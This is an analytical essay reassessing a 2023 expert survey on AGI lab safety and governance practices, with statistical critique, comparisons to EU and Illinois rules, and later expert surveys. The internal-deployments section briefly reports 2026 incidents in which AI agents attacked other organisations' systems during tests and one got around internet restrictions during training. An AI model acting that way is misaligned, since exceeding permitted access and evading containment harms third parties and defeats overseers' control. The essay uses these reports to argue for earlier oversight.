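The open-sourcing statement is the most likely to involve a real disagreement about aims, because people value openness for its own sake and almost everyone took a side. Yet at least six of the seven dissenters also supported "appropriate" restrictions on who can use powerful models and how, which are difficult to enforce once a model is freely available. They may have thought that a licence was enough, that few models are dangerous enough to need restrictions, or that the statement's burden of proof was too heavy. Only the first two are reasons to favour openness, so the disagreement could still be partly about wording.

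The statement on capability jumps is the hardest to interpret. At least two of the six people who disagreed with it thought a lab should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. At most two of them opposed such a pause, because only two people in the whole survey did. At least four of the six also didn't oppose increasing computing power gradually, since only two people in the survey did. This suggests that the absolute ban on deployment put them off, but the evidence is weak with so few people. Even an exact count of the overlaps wouldn't show whether they were worried about losing a race, withholding a useful product or enforcing an unclear rule.

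## Comparing lab respondents with academics and civil society

Schuett and colleagues report that lab respondents agreed with the statements more than academics and civil society respondents did. Lab respondents had an overall mean score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The differences between lab respondents and each of the other two groups were statistically significant. They found no significant difference between academics and civil society, or between any of the sectors on any single statement.

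They take this to suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more, but the finding doesn't hold up. The test behind it counts each person many times, one of the published test results is impossible, and the paper's own tables show academics with the highest average. The finding would be useful if it were true, because a company could hardly dismiss the recommendations as outsiders' demands when its own staff supported them most.

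### How the tests work

The main test was the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups using every possible pair of one lab respondent and one academic. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the lab respondent has the higher score, with ties counting as half. With 25 lab respondents and 13 academics there are 325 pairs, so U should be about 162.5 if the sectors don't differ. The further U is from 162.5, the smaller the p-value, which is the probability of getting a U at least that far away if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume that the steps on the answer scale are equal.

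The researchers also used the chi-squared test, which compares the number of people who gave each answer with the number expected if sector made no difference. For example, the sector tables cover 47 people, 25 of whom worked at labs. Of the 47, 44 agreed that labs should pause the development of dangerous models and three did not. If sector made no difference, one would expect about 1.6 of those three to be lab respondents, but all three were. The test adds up such discrepancies, which here gives a p-value of about 0.09. The test is unreliable when the expected numbers are this small, as they often are in a survey where hardly anyone disagrees.

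Even if the sectors held identical views, testing fifty statements would probably produce two or three p-values below 0.05 by chance. Schuett and colleagues therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold. The smallest of the fifty p-values has to be below 0.05 ÷ 50, or 0.001. If it passes, the next smallest has to be below 0.05 ÷ 49, and so on until one fails.

### Why the overall test is unreliable

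Schuett and colleagues report a U of 1,106,715 for the comparison between labs and civil society. If they had compared one average score per person, with 25 people in one group and 13 in the other, U couldn't have been higher than 325. They must have pooled the individual ratings instead, so that each person counted up to fifty times.

The Mann-Whitney test assumes that observations are independent, but ratings from the same person probably aren't. Someone who is generous about audits is probably also generous about red teaming. If 25 lab respondents each rate fifty statements, treating the 1,250 ratings as if they came from 1,250 different people would make the result look more certain than it is.

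Under a standard approximation, pooling understates the variance of a group's average by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of ratings each person gives and r is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. Lab respondents gave about 45 ratings each, excluding "I don't know" answers. Even with an illustrative correlation of only 0.1, the factor would be 5.4. The standard error would then be too small by a factor of about 2.3, and a published p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.16.

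The published U can't be right, even for pooled ratings. If all 25 lab respondents and all 13 civil society respondents had rated every statement, there would be 1,250 lab ratings and 650 civil society ratings, or 812,500 pairs. U can't exceed the number of pairs, but the published figure is 36% higher. To reach it, the second group would need at least 886 ratings, and so at least 18 people. Schuett and colleagues may have compared the labs with a larger group by mistake, or the number may be a misprint.

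### The averages don't match

The sector tables in *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) give each group's mean score for each statement. Averaging those scores should roughly reproduce the overall means. The first row below is the published result, and the other three are calculated from the sector tables.

| | Lab respondents | Academics | Civil society | Academics and civil society together |
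|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published overall mean | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 | not given |
| Average of the 30 required statements | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Average of the 20 optional statements | 1.43 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Average of all fifty | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

Civil society's average of 1.34 is close to the published figure, but the averages for academics and lab respondents differ substantially from theirs. Academics rank first in the tables but last in the published comparison. On the required statements, which avoid bias from respondents choosing what to answer, lab respondents have the lowest average of the three groups.

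The finding still doesn't hold when statements are weighted by how many people answered them. The average of all individual ratings is 1.44 both for lab respondents and for academics and civil society respondents combined.

Some of the mismatch could come from how the researchers assigned people to sectors. They report 13 respondents each from academia and civil society, but the tables contain 11 of each, probably because some people ticked two sectors. This can't easily explain the labs' figure, since the lab group has 25 members in both the description and the tables. It could explain the academics' figure only if the two extra people had an average score below zero, meaning they disagreed with the statements on balance. That is possible, but two people with dual affiliations would then account for the whole result.

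Outsiders can't settle the matter without the withheld sector data. Schuett and colleagues could settle it by averaging each respondent's ratings and rerunning the test on those averages. Their blog post repeats all three published means without a correction.

Until then, nobody should cite the survey as evidence that lab employees support these practices more, or less, than other experts do. The gap of 0.11 on the required statements is small, and a few respondents could have produced it. There is also no good reason to think inviting more academics would have lowered the survey's overall agreement.

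The gap is larger on the optional statements, where lab respondents' average ratings were 0.23 higher overall and higher on 16 of the 20 statements. But only 11 to 14 of the 22 academic and civil society respondents rated each one. If the more enthusiastic of them tended to stop after the required part, the gap would reflect who answered the optional statements.

### The largest gaps on single statements

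These eight statements have the largest differences between lab respondents and the other two groups combined. An asterisk marks the optional ones.

| Statement | Lab respondents | Academics | Civil society | Academics and civil society together | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny by rival labs* | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 | +0.97 |
| Notify a state actor | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.23 | −0.68 |
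| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.91 | −0.55 |
| Board risk committee* | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.08 | +0.53 |
| Enterprise risk management | 0.71 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 1.24 | −0.53 |
| Security standards | 1.27 | 1.89 | 1.70 | 1.79 | −0.52 |
| Researcher access to models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 | +0.48 |
| Publish internal risk assessments* | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.17 | +0.48 |

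The paper doesn't publish the answers behind these means, but for some statements it is possible to work them out. The totals for all respondents, the group means and the standard errors together leave only one combination that fits:

| Statement | Group | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training of dangerous models | Labs | 15 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
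| | Others | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrutiny by rival labs | Labs | 5 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Others | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Researcher access to models | Labs | 13 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Others | 4 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Running the Mann-Whitney test properly on these counts, with one rating per person, gives p-values of about 0.01 for pausing and 0.02 for each of the other two statements. Each result would be significant if the researchers had tested only that statement. But these are the most striking results out of fifty, and all three p-values are well above the threshold of 0.001.

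The sectors may have disagreed even though no difference between them was statistically significant. With groups this small, only a very large difference would pass the corrected threshold, and Schuett and colleagues warn that such tests "may lack sensitivity". The gaps are tentative, and a later survey could check them.

None of the lab respondents who gave a rating disagreed with scrutiny by rival labs, while six of the other respondents were in favour and five were against. Lab respondents may have trusted fellow specialists to find real problems. Researchers like them would also be examining rivals' models as well as having their own examined. An academic might have worried that competitors would go easy on each other.

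### Pausing development

Of 51 respondents, 47 agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Among lab respondents, 22 of 25 (88%) agreed, although their mean score was lower than that of the other respondents (1.36 versus 1.91). All 22 academics and civil society respondents in the tables agreed.

Most of the gap comes from how strongly people agreed and from two lab respondents, who were the only people in the survey to disagree. Among lab respondents, 60% strongly agreed, compared with 91% of the others. Without the two who disagreed, the lab mean would rise from 1.36 to 1.61, much closer to the others' mean but still below it.

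Lab staff may have been a little less firm because the burden of a pause would fall on them, because they were more aware of how hard it is to say when a capability is "sufficiently dangerous", or because they were more worried about competitors carrying on. The survey had no questions about who should decide on a pause, how long it should last, or what the lab should have to show before resuming.

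Since the survey, Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 after incidents involving its agents, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Management made these decisions, so they are weak evidence of what employees think.

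### Were lab staff wary of outside authority?

Lab respondents gave lower scores than other respondents to notifying a state actor before a release, registering large training runs with a state actor (0.87 against 1.32), and complying with external security standards. This could mean they disliked answering to anyone outside the company.

Lab respondents supported outside scrutiny about as strongly as academics and civil society respondents did. They rated third-party model audits at 1.80, compared with 1.82 for the other two groups. The scores were 1.76 and 1.73 for external red teams, and 1.62 and 1.59 for increasing outside scrutiny as models become more capable. Lab respondents more strongly supported publishing internal risk assessments and giving independent researchers access to models. One of the practices they supported less was an internal audit team, which is part of the company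 (1.12 against 1.55).

A narrower version of the idea is that lab staff were wary of governments in particular. The strongest evidence for this is how people responded to the statement on notifying a state actor. The published figures are consistent with either 14 of the 25 lab respondents and 19 of the 22 others agreeing, or 16 and 17. In both cases, at least four of the five people who disagreed worked at labs, as did all three who answered "I don't know".

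The evidence that lab respondents were more reluctant to have labs report to outsiders is mixed. They supported reporting accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs about as strongly as the others did (1.71 against 1.68). On registering training runs, they scored 0.87, close to civil society's 1.00, while academics scored 1.64. The gap may therefore have as much to do with academics' enthusiasm as with lab respondents' reluctance. Perhaps lab staff accepted that governments should hear about accidents but saw less point in telling them about every large training run or release. That would fit the scores, but the explanation was proposed only after seeing them.

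A few respondents also have a large effect on these averages. The published figures show that all three respondents who strongly disagreed with complying with security standards worked at labs. Without them, the lab mean would be 1.79, the same as the others'. The two people who strongly disagreed with enterprise risk management also worked at labs, and leaving them out would raise the lab mean from 0.71 to 1.07, against 1.24 for the others. The lower lab scores on these two statements therefore mostly reflect a few strong objections rather than a general view among lab staff.

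Most of the lab respondents could have come from Google DeepMind, so a difference between "labs" and "academia" could partly be a difference between safety researchers at one company and academics at a few universities.

### Gender and other groupings

Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between the 32 men and 14 women, either overall or on any single statement. In the tables, however, women had a mean score of 1.55 across all fifty statements, compared with 1.39 for men, and scored higher on 38 of them. The 0.16 gap in mean scores is about five times the gap between lab respondents and the other two groups combined.

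Strangely, the smaller gap was significant and the larger one, between men and women, wasn't. A rough calculation suggests that a test on pooled ratings would have found both significant, so the researchers may have run the two comparisons differently. With only 14 women, the null result is safer to report, but it doesn't show that men and women held the same views.

The cluster analysis, which used gender and sector as well as the ratings, found no distinct groups of respondents. It therefore doesn't suggest that lab staff formed a separate group.

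## Using the findings in company reviews, standards and law

Schuett and colleagues describe a simple four-step model of how a practice becomes law. Companies first experiment with different ways of governing themselves. Best practices emerge from these experiments, standards bodies draw on them when writing standards, and legislators turn the standards into law. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the steps often happen in parallel.

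"Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance" suggests that companies could do a gap analysis, comparing their practices with the fifty statements to find what is missing. It also suggests that legislators in the US, the EU and the UK could consult the ratings when deciding what to require, and that standards bodies could use them to adapt general risk management standards to AGI labs.

The survey paper's most specific advice concerned the standards that CEN-CENELEC, a cooperation between two European standards organisations, was writing for the EU's AI Act. The table compares this advice with the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

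| Suggestion from 2023 | Closest provision in the 2025 code |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before training | Lighter tests at points the company chooses, and a full assessment at the latest before the model goes on the market |
| Evaluate dangerous capabilities | State-of-the-art evaluations for each serious risk |
| Pause if capabilities are dangerous enough | Continue developing, selling or using the model only if its risks are acceptable |
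| Board risk committee, chief risk officer, internal audit | All three appear as examples of how to assign responsibility for risk |

The survey and the code match closely except on training, where the code allows a company to start with less than a full assessment. Markus Anderljung, one of the survey's authors, was a vice-chair of one of the code's working groups, but the match doesn't show that the survey influenced the code, because many of these ideas were already in the literature in 2023.

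Europe also departed from the four-step order. The AI Act first set general duties, and the code then specified the practices. When the code's first draft proposed outside testing, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act did not provide for external audits.

The code defines a best practice as one that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The survey measured acceptance among selected individuals. Half of them worked at labs, but they did not speak for their employers, so 98% agreement in the survey doesn't make something a best practice in the code's sense.

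### What stands in the way

At GovAI's workshop in May 2023, one participant distinguished between obstacles to identifying best practices and obstacles to getting companies to adopt them. Schuett and colleagues held the workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to report what was said but not who said it, so readers can't tell whether lab staff or their critics raised a given obstacle.

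Participants said the lack of evaluation criteria made it harder to work out best practices. Without criteria, an auditor can test a model but can't say whether it passed. Participants also mentioned disputed definitions, disagreement about how soon AGI might arrive, and a field that changes faster than people can refine its practices.

The obstacles to adoption were mostly about incentives:

- **Competition.** Labs are tempted to race, and each may be willing to give up some profit for safety only if its rivals do the same.
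- **Antitrust law.** Two competitors that agree to delay their next models may be acting for safety, but to a regulator this could look like an agreement to restrict supply.
- **Liability.** A lab that never investigated a risk has no record of it for a plaintiff to use, so the law may reward ignorance.

Participants suggested that a third party could check whether labs followed best practices and speak more freely about problems than lab employees can. They also wanted binding regulation, as well as a detailed study of each lab's existing practices that would make gap analyses easier.

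Some of this has since happened, with mixed results. A law that covers all the main competitors weakens the excuse that rivals won't comply. The EU code weakens it less, because a company can withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. On liability, the code's preamble states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is unlikely to stop an American plaintiff from quoting the report.

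Evaluation criteria remain the biggest gap. Under the European Commission's code, each company defines its own risk levels and explains why it considers a risk acceptable. Two companies could therefore get identical test results, make opposite decisions about a release, and both comply with the code.

### Checking one result at a time

Schuett and colleagues recommended gap analysis but didn't describe how to do one. For a single statement, five steps are enough:

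1. Read the full statement instead of its title, and note what it leaves open.
2. Check how many people answered, how many agreed and how many didn't know.
3. Turn the statement into a requirement that someone could check, with a deadline and a record.
4. Look for evidence of what the company does now. A published policy shows what it promised, while contracts, logs and dated reports show what it did.
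5. Ask whether the respondents in 2023 were rating the same thing that the company does today.

Most of the work is in the third step because the statements are abstract. The survey measured experts' support for the original wording, so any detail the company adds needs its own justification.

### First case: third-party model audits

One survey statement is that labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. It specifies who arranges the audit and when, but not what the auditor examines, how much access they get, how independent they must be, or what happens if the model does badly. The word "commission" also suggests that the lab chooses and pays its own auditor.

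The denominator is straightforward, since the statement was compulsory and nobody answered "I don't know".

A company could borrow from newer rules to turn the statement into a requirement, but these rules differ widely. The EU code is about testing models, whereas the audits required by Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) check compliance. The Illinois act was the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

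| | Survey statement (2023) | EU code (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | The model | The model, for serious risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks |
| When | Before deployment | Before the model goes on the market | Every year, from 2028 at the earliest |
| Who must arrange it | AGI labs | Signatories with the most advanced models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year |
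| Independence and skill | "Third-party" | Independent, with relevant expertise and secure systems | Rules on competence and conflicts of interest |
| Who sees the result | Not specified | The EU's AI Office gets any available reports | The Act has rules on publication |

The code comes closest to what respondents endorsed, and it is much more detailed. Companies must give evaluators adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They must also give evaluators enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without the evaluators' permission.

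A company can skip external testing in two cases. The first is when it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second is when the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the code came out and never went through the code's process, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

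The Illinois audit instead checks whether large developers comply with the Act's framework requirements, which include writing and publishing a framework for handling catastrophic risks, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from companies documenting their processes to showing that the processes work. The audit is valuable, but an auditor could in principle complete it without testing a model, and an annual audit may come months after a release.

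The Act addresses outside testing separately. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer that deploys a new or substantially modified model must publish a report that includes the extent of "any involvement by third-party evaluators". The word "any" suggests that a developer could report no involvement.

Illinois law gives companies more guidance on auditor independence than the survey does. Auditors must meet specific criteria, including on financial ties, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar AI laws but don't require independent audits.

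The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). As described there, it is closer to the survey's statements on governance audits and board risk committees than to the one on model audits, because an auditor could review a company's internal controls without testing a model.

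A company that wanted to follow the survey statement could combine these sources into a requirement such as "Before each major release, an outside team with no financial stake in the company tests the model for at least 20 business days, including a version without safeguards, and reports to the board before the board decides on the release." An internal reviewer could check this against the contract, the access logs, the report and the board minutes. If the team had only eight days, the company would miss the code's benchmark but still do what the survey statement recommends.

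Outsiders have to rely on public information. In *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compares the external testing of eight companies' models with the code's provisions. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) examines whether companies' safety frameworks mention audits. One framework requires regular third-party audits of security controls for highly capable models. Others don't mention internal or external audit functions, and some companies had no public safety framework.

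A security audit checks whether someone could steal the model, while a model audit checks what the model can do. A company could pass a security audit every year without ever commissioning a model audit, so a reviewer who searches only for the word "audit" would wrongly credit it with model audits.

A company's public silence about a practice is only weak evidence that the company doesn't follow it. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public plans for third-party model audits at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. But they also found no public statement that Anthropic monitored its deployed systems, though they strongly suspected that it did.

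The 2023 rating is still good evidence that these experts wanted outsiders to examine models before release. It is less useful now because the debate is about who the auditor should be and what the auditor may see, which respondents did not rate.

### Second case: internal deployments

The second case involves the statement that labs should treat internal deployments, such as using a model to write code, "similarly to external deployments" and, in particular, assess the risks beforehand. The statement ranked 45th of fifty by mean score.

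Despite the statement's low rank, 28 of the 36 people who answered agreed with it, 10 strongly and 18 somewhat. Four were neutral, three disagreed and one didn't know. The mean score of 0.97 is low mainly because most of the support was mild. The statement was optional, and 15 people skipped it. Even if none of them would have agreed, the 28 who did are a majority of the 51.

Lab respondents did not bring this item's score down. Their mean was 1.10, compared with 1.17 for academics and 0.50 for civil society, though the last two figures are based on very few people.

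The statement needs a clearer trigger before a company can check whether it complies. Unlike a released model, which has a launch date, a model used internally may spread gradually from its developers to the rest of the company. A workable requirement might be: "Before a new model can change company code, use company passwords or reach the internet, someone outside the development team assesses the risks and approves its permissions." The evidence would be the date of the approval and the date the model first got access.

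Newer rules cover internal use, but less strictly than release. Under the European Commission's code, companies run lighter tests throughout a model's life, which they can tie to events such as giving more people access or adding new tools. They must also describe how they have used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. The full risk assessment is due only before the model goes on the market, unless an earlier result prompts one.

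According to LegiScan's summary of the Illinois bill, *IL SB0315*, a large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, and the developer must periodically submit summaries of its assessments of those risks. A summary could arrive well after the developer has started using a model internally.

Several incidents in 2026 showed why internal activity matters. In July, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training,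 according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

In all of these incidents, the models acted outside their permitted scope during training or testing, so a practice that starts when a company prepares a public release would have come too late. Seven of the fifty statements, including those on model audits and external red teams, have the deployment of a powerful model as their deadline.

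Even the statement on internal deployments might not have helped, because a company may not count a training run or a test as a deployment. A company could cause an incident while running the dangerous capability evaluations that nearly every respondent wanted.

Of the survey's 51 respondents, 41 agreed that labs should contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for instance by cutting them off from other networks. But labs often run tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so they would have to contain it before testing. The survey also found that 96% agreed labs should have and practise an emergency plan, which might include switching systems off. One respondent suggested evaluating models during training and being ready to stop any run that looked risky.

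None of the survey's fifty statements is specifically about checking that a test environment is sealed, limiting what an agent can do inside it, or watching the agent while the test runs. A company that used only the survey for its gap analysis could miss all three.

The 2023 rating fits present conditions poorly. Respondents who read "using models for writing code" that spring were probably thinking of an employee with a coding assistant, and may not have considered large groups of agents working with little supervision. The incidents are a good reason to review internal use earlier than 45th, though they don't prove that the respondents were wrong, and a risk assessment might not have prevented the incidents.

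### Claims the ratings can't support

The 98% figure is easy to misuse as evidence of support for a particular mandate. It doesn't show that 98% of experts support Illinois's audit law, for example, because the survey statement was about auditing models before deployment, and the law requires annual audits of compliance. The statement on third-party *governance* audits is a closer match, and 32 of 37 people agreed with it, but it didn't mention a legal duty either. An accurate citation would be: "In a 2023 survey, 50 of 51 selected experts agreed that AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models."

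Another misuse is to treat the ranking as a list of priorities. Schuett and colleagues encourage this by writing in their blog post that US regulators and legislators can use the findings "to prioritize different policy interventions". The ratings can help a legislator find proposals that experts like these are unlikely to resist much, but they don't measure importance. A company that worked down the list would start with several things it already does and reach the practice on internal deployments after 44 others.

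People also infer from the ratings that companies are failing. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* objected that the paper's call for better risk governance relied on this inference, and the ratings alone do not support it.

The better argument combines the survey ratings with public information about labs. Besides the missing board risk committees, labs did not seem to have a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, although 30 of 38 respondents supported having a chief risk officer and 44 of 51 supported having an internal audit team. Schuett and colleagues point out this gap when they discuss individual statements, but their policy recommendation mentions only the "findings", so someone who reads only the recommendation misses the public information.

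The fuller argument still depends on whether a company without a particular job title also lacks the corresponding function. The EU code allows a board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee risk. It also allows a vice president to do the work of a chief risk officer, provided that person isn't also responsible for research, product development or other core business that creates the risk. Under the code, a company can also use an equivalent to an internal audit function.

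A gap analysis should accept different job titles but insist on independence. Whether or not a lab has a chief risk officer, the reviewer should find out who can challenge a release and whether that person also runs the product.

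## Designing a survey that would say more

Two later surveys asked experts more demanding questions about some of the same practices, and a third study had experts rate AI risks over several rounds. A new survey could copy ideas from all three and avoid a few of their mistakes. One search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no direct repeat of the 2023 survey, but a single search is not enough to rule one out.

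### Twenty-seven measures against four risks

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce the risks of the largest general-purpose models. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a quarter completed the questionnaire. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one.

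Respondents judged each measure four times, once for each type of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and bias and discrimination. They marked how far they agreed that the measure would effectively reduce that risk, assuming it was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible" and explain their answers in a text box. Finally, they chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

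The table compares the results with the closest ones from 2023. Each range gives the lowest and highest agreement a measure drew across the risks.

| Measure | 2023: labs should do this | 2024: this would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents | 96% | 70–91% (together with sharing security information) |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 98% | 70–86% |
| Third-party model audits | 98% | 62–87% |
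| Risk-focused governance | 79–86% (chief risk officer, board risk committee, internal audit) | 59–79% (these three and others as one measure) |
| Whistleblower protections | not asked | 66–75% |

The lower figures don't mean that support fell. Someone can want every model audited and still doubt that an audit does much about discrimination. Someone can also think a measure would work without supporting it, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading their results as endorsements, since they left out costs.

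The 2024 results do support ranking audits, risk assessments and incident reporting near the top. The agreement is more convincing because the respondents were so different. Only six of the 76 in 2024 worked in industry, whereas 25 of the 51 in 2023 worked at labs. The two surveys weren't fully independent, though. Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, commented on the 2024 paper, and their co-author Lennart Heim was one of its respondents.

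The more detailed questions revealed doubts about checking who a lab's customers are. Nobody disagreed with this practice in 2023, but in 2024 it drew the most "not feasible" answers of any measure (9%) and scored relatively low on effectiveness. Many experts were sceptical in their comments, saying that state-backed attackers can get around the checks, that they don't work for open models people run themselves, and that they could violate users' privacy. Opinion on advanced information security was also mixed. One expert called it a "bare minimum", and another saw little connection between stolen models and discrimination.

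Uuk and colleagues also report that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible, but this figure is the share who didn't tick "not feasible", so it includes people who answered "I don't know". That option covered only scientific and technical obstacles, so a measure that was possible but prohibitively expensive would still count as feasible. Only 24 respondents commented on feasibility, and their views were mixed. A better questionnaire would ask about feasibility separately, so that someone could call a measure effective but not yet possible.

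### Ninety-eight statements about thresholds

A threshold in AI governance is a point beyond which a company has to take extra precautions. In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, using the same answer scale as the 2023 survey. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results in August 2025. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part. Most of the invitations went to a network of experts who advise the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. About a quarter of the respondents who gave their sector worked in the public sector.

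This time respondents rejected several statements, whereas no statement in 2023 had a negative mean score. The mean was −1.43 for the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds and −0.42 for the statement that governments alone should. The experts still agreed on much, most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a company has exceeded a threshold (1.56).

That result fits the strong support for outside audits in 2023. The statement that accredited third parties should do the verifying scored 1.28, but a version that allowed "unaccredited or accredited" auditors scored 0.46 and was among the five statements with the widest spread of answers. The 2023 statement specified only a "third party", so the 98% who agreed with it may have differed on whether auditors need accreditation.

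The experts also rated what companies should do after crossing three kinds of threshold. A training compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model. A capability threshold combines what a model can do with the safeguards that would be adequate for it. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. These are the mean scores:

| What the company should do | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Red line |
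|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Notify an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Notify its own board | not asked | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Pause development and deployment | not asked | 0.83 (if it has no adequate safeguards) | 1.27 |

Support for notifying the authorities therefore depended on the reason, and respondents slightly preferred an independent body to the government in each case. In the 2023 survey, 73% supported the statement on notifying a state actor, but it did not specify which body to notify or any danger beyond a model being "powerful".

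The scores for pausing varied in the same way. A more general statement that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development scored only 0.50 and had the second-widest spread of answers in the survey. In 2023, 92% of respondents agreed that labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but many of them may have been thinking of something like a red line.

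If both teams calculated standard deviation in the same way, the 2024 thresholds survey had more lukewarm averages than the 2023 survey but no wider splits among experts. Its largest standard deviation was 0.97, compared with about 1.17 for the 2023 statement on avoiding capability jumps.

Schuett and colleagues also found differences between the answers of private-sector respondents and everyone else. On average, private-sector respondents leaned against using computing power to decide which systems need further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). All five published averages for the private sector are multiples of one twelfth, and all five for the others are multiples of one thirty-third, so the comparison was probably between 12 people and 33. The researchers picked out the largest gaps from 98 statements and report no correction for this, so some of the gaps may be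 due to chance.

A public consultation with six open questions ran alongside the survey and drew 45 participants. It helped explain why people disagreed about computing power. Nineteen participants valued computing power as a stand-in for a model's capabilities that regulators can check in advance, while 25 considered it an imperfect measure of risk. The consultation was less useful for reaching new people, since at least three participants had also answered the expert survey.

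### Three rounds on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, give their reasons, see what the others said and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 participants. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included policymakers from national governments and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. The 2023 survey seems to have lacked such government experts.

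The panel rated 24 risks, including cyberattacks, loss of privacy and power centralisation. For each risk, the experts divided 100% of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming pragmatic ones. Without new precautions, they gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance with pragmatic precautions.

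These results can't be used to rank the practices in the 2023 survey. The experts judged "pragmatic mitigations" as a package, so their answers don't show whether audits or red teaming would contribute more.

The study shows how hard it is to write a precise scale. It defined catastrophic harm as, for instance, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. The level below it, "severe", covered financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither definition as printed. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to these definitions could move a risk across the 10% mark. The scale also didn't cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the experts were told to adapt the column on human rights. Several commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about this instruction more than a view of the risk, which readers could have missed if they had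 seen only the scores.

### Choosing who answers

A better survey would start with a published rule for who gets an invitation. The rule might include everyone who has published at least two works on the safety or governance of advanced AI in the past three years, or who has spent a year in a job responsible for either. Other researchers could then apply the rule and check whether they get a similar list, which nobody can do with the 2023 list.

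Choosing invitees by a published rule would lower the response rate, because it would bring in strangers who feel no personal obligation to the researchers. The response rate was 55% for the 2023 survey, 44% for the thresholds survey and 25% for the survey by Uuk and colleagues. A published rule would also make it easier to guess who took part. Publishing the number of invitees in each sector, without their names, would limit that risk.

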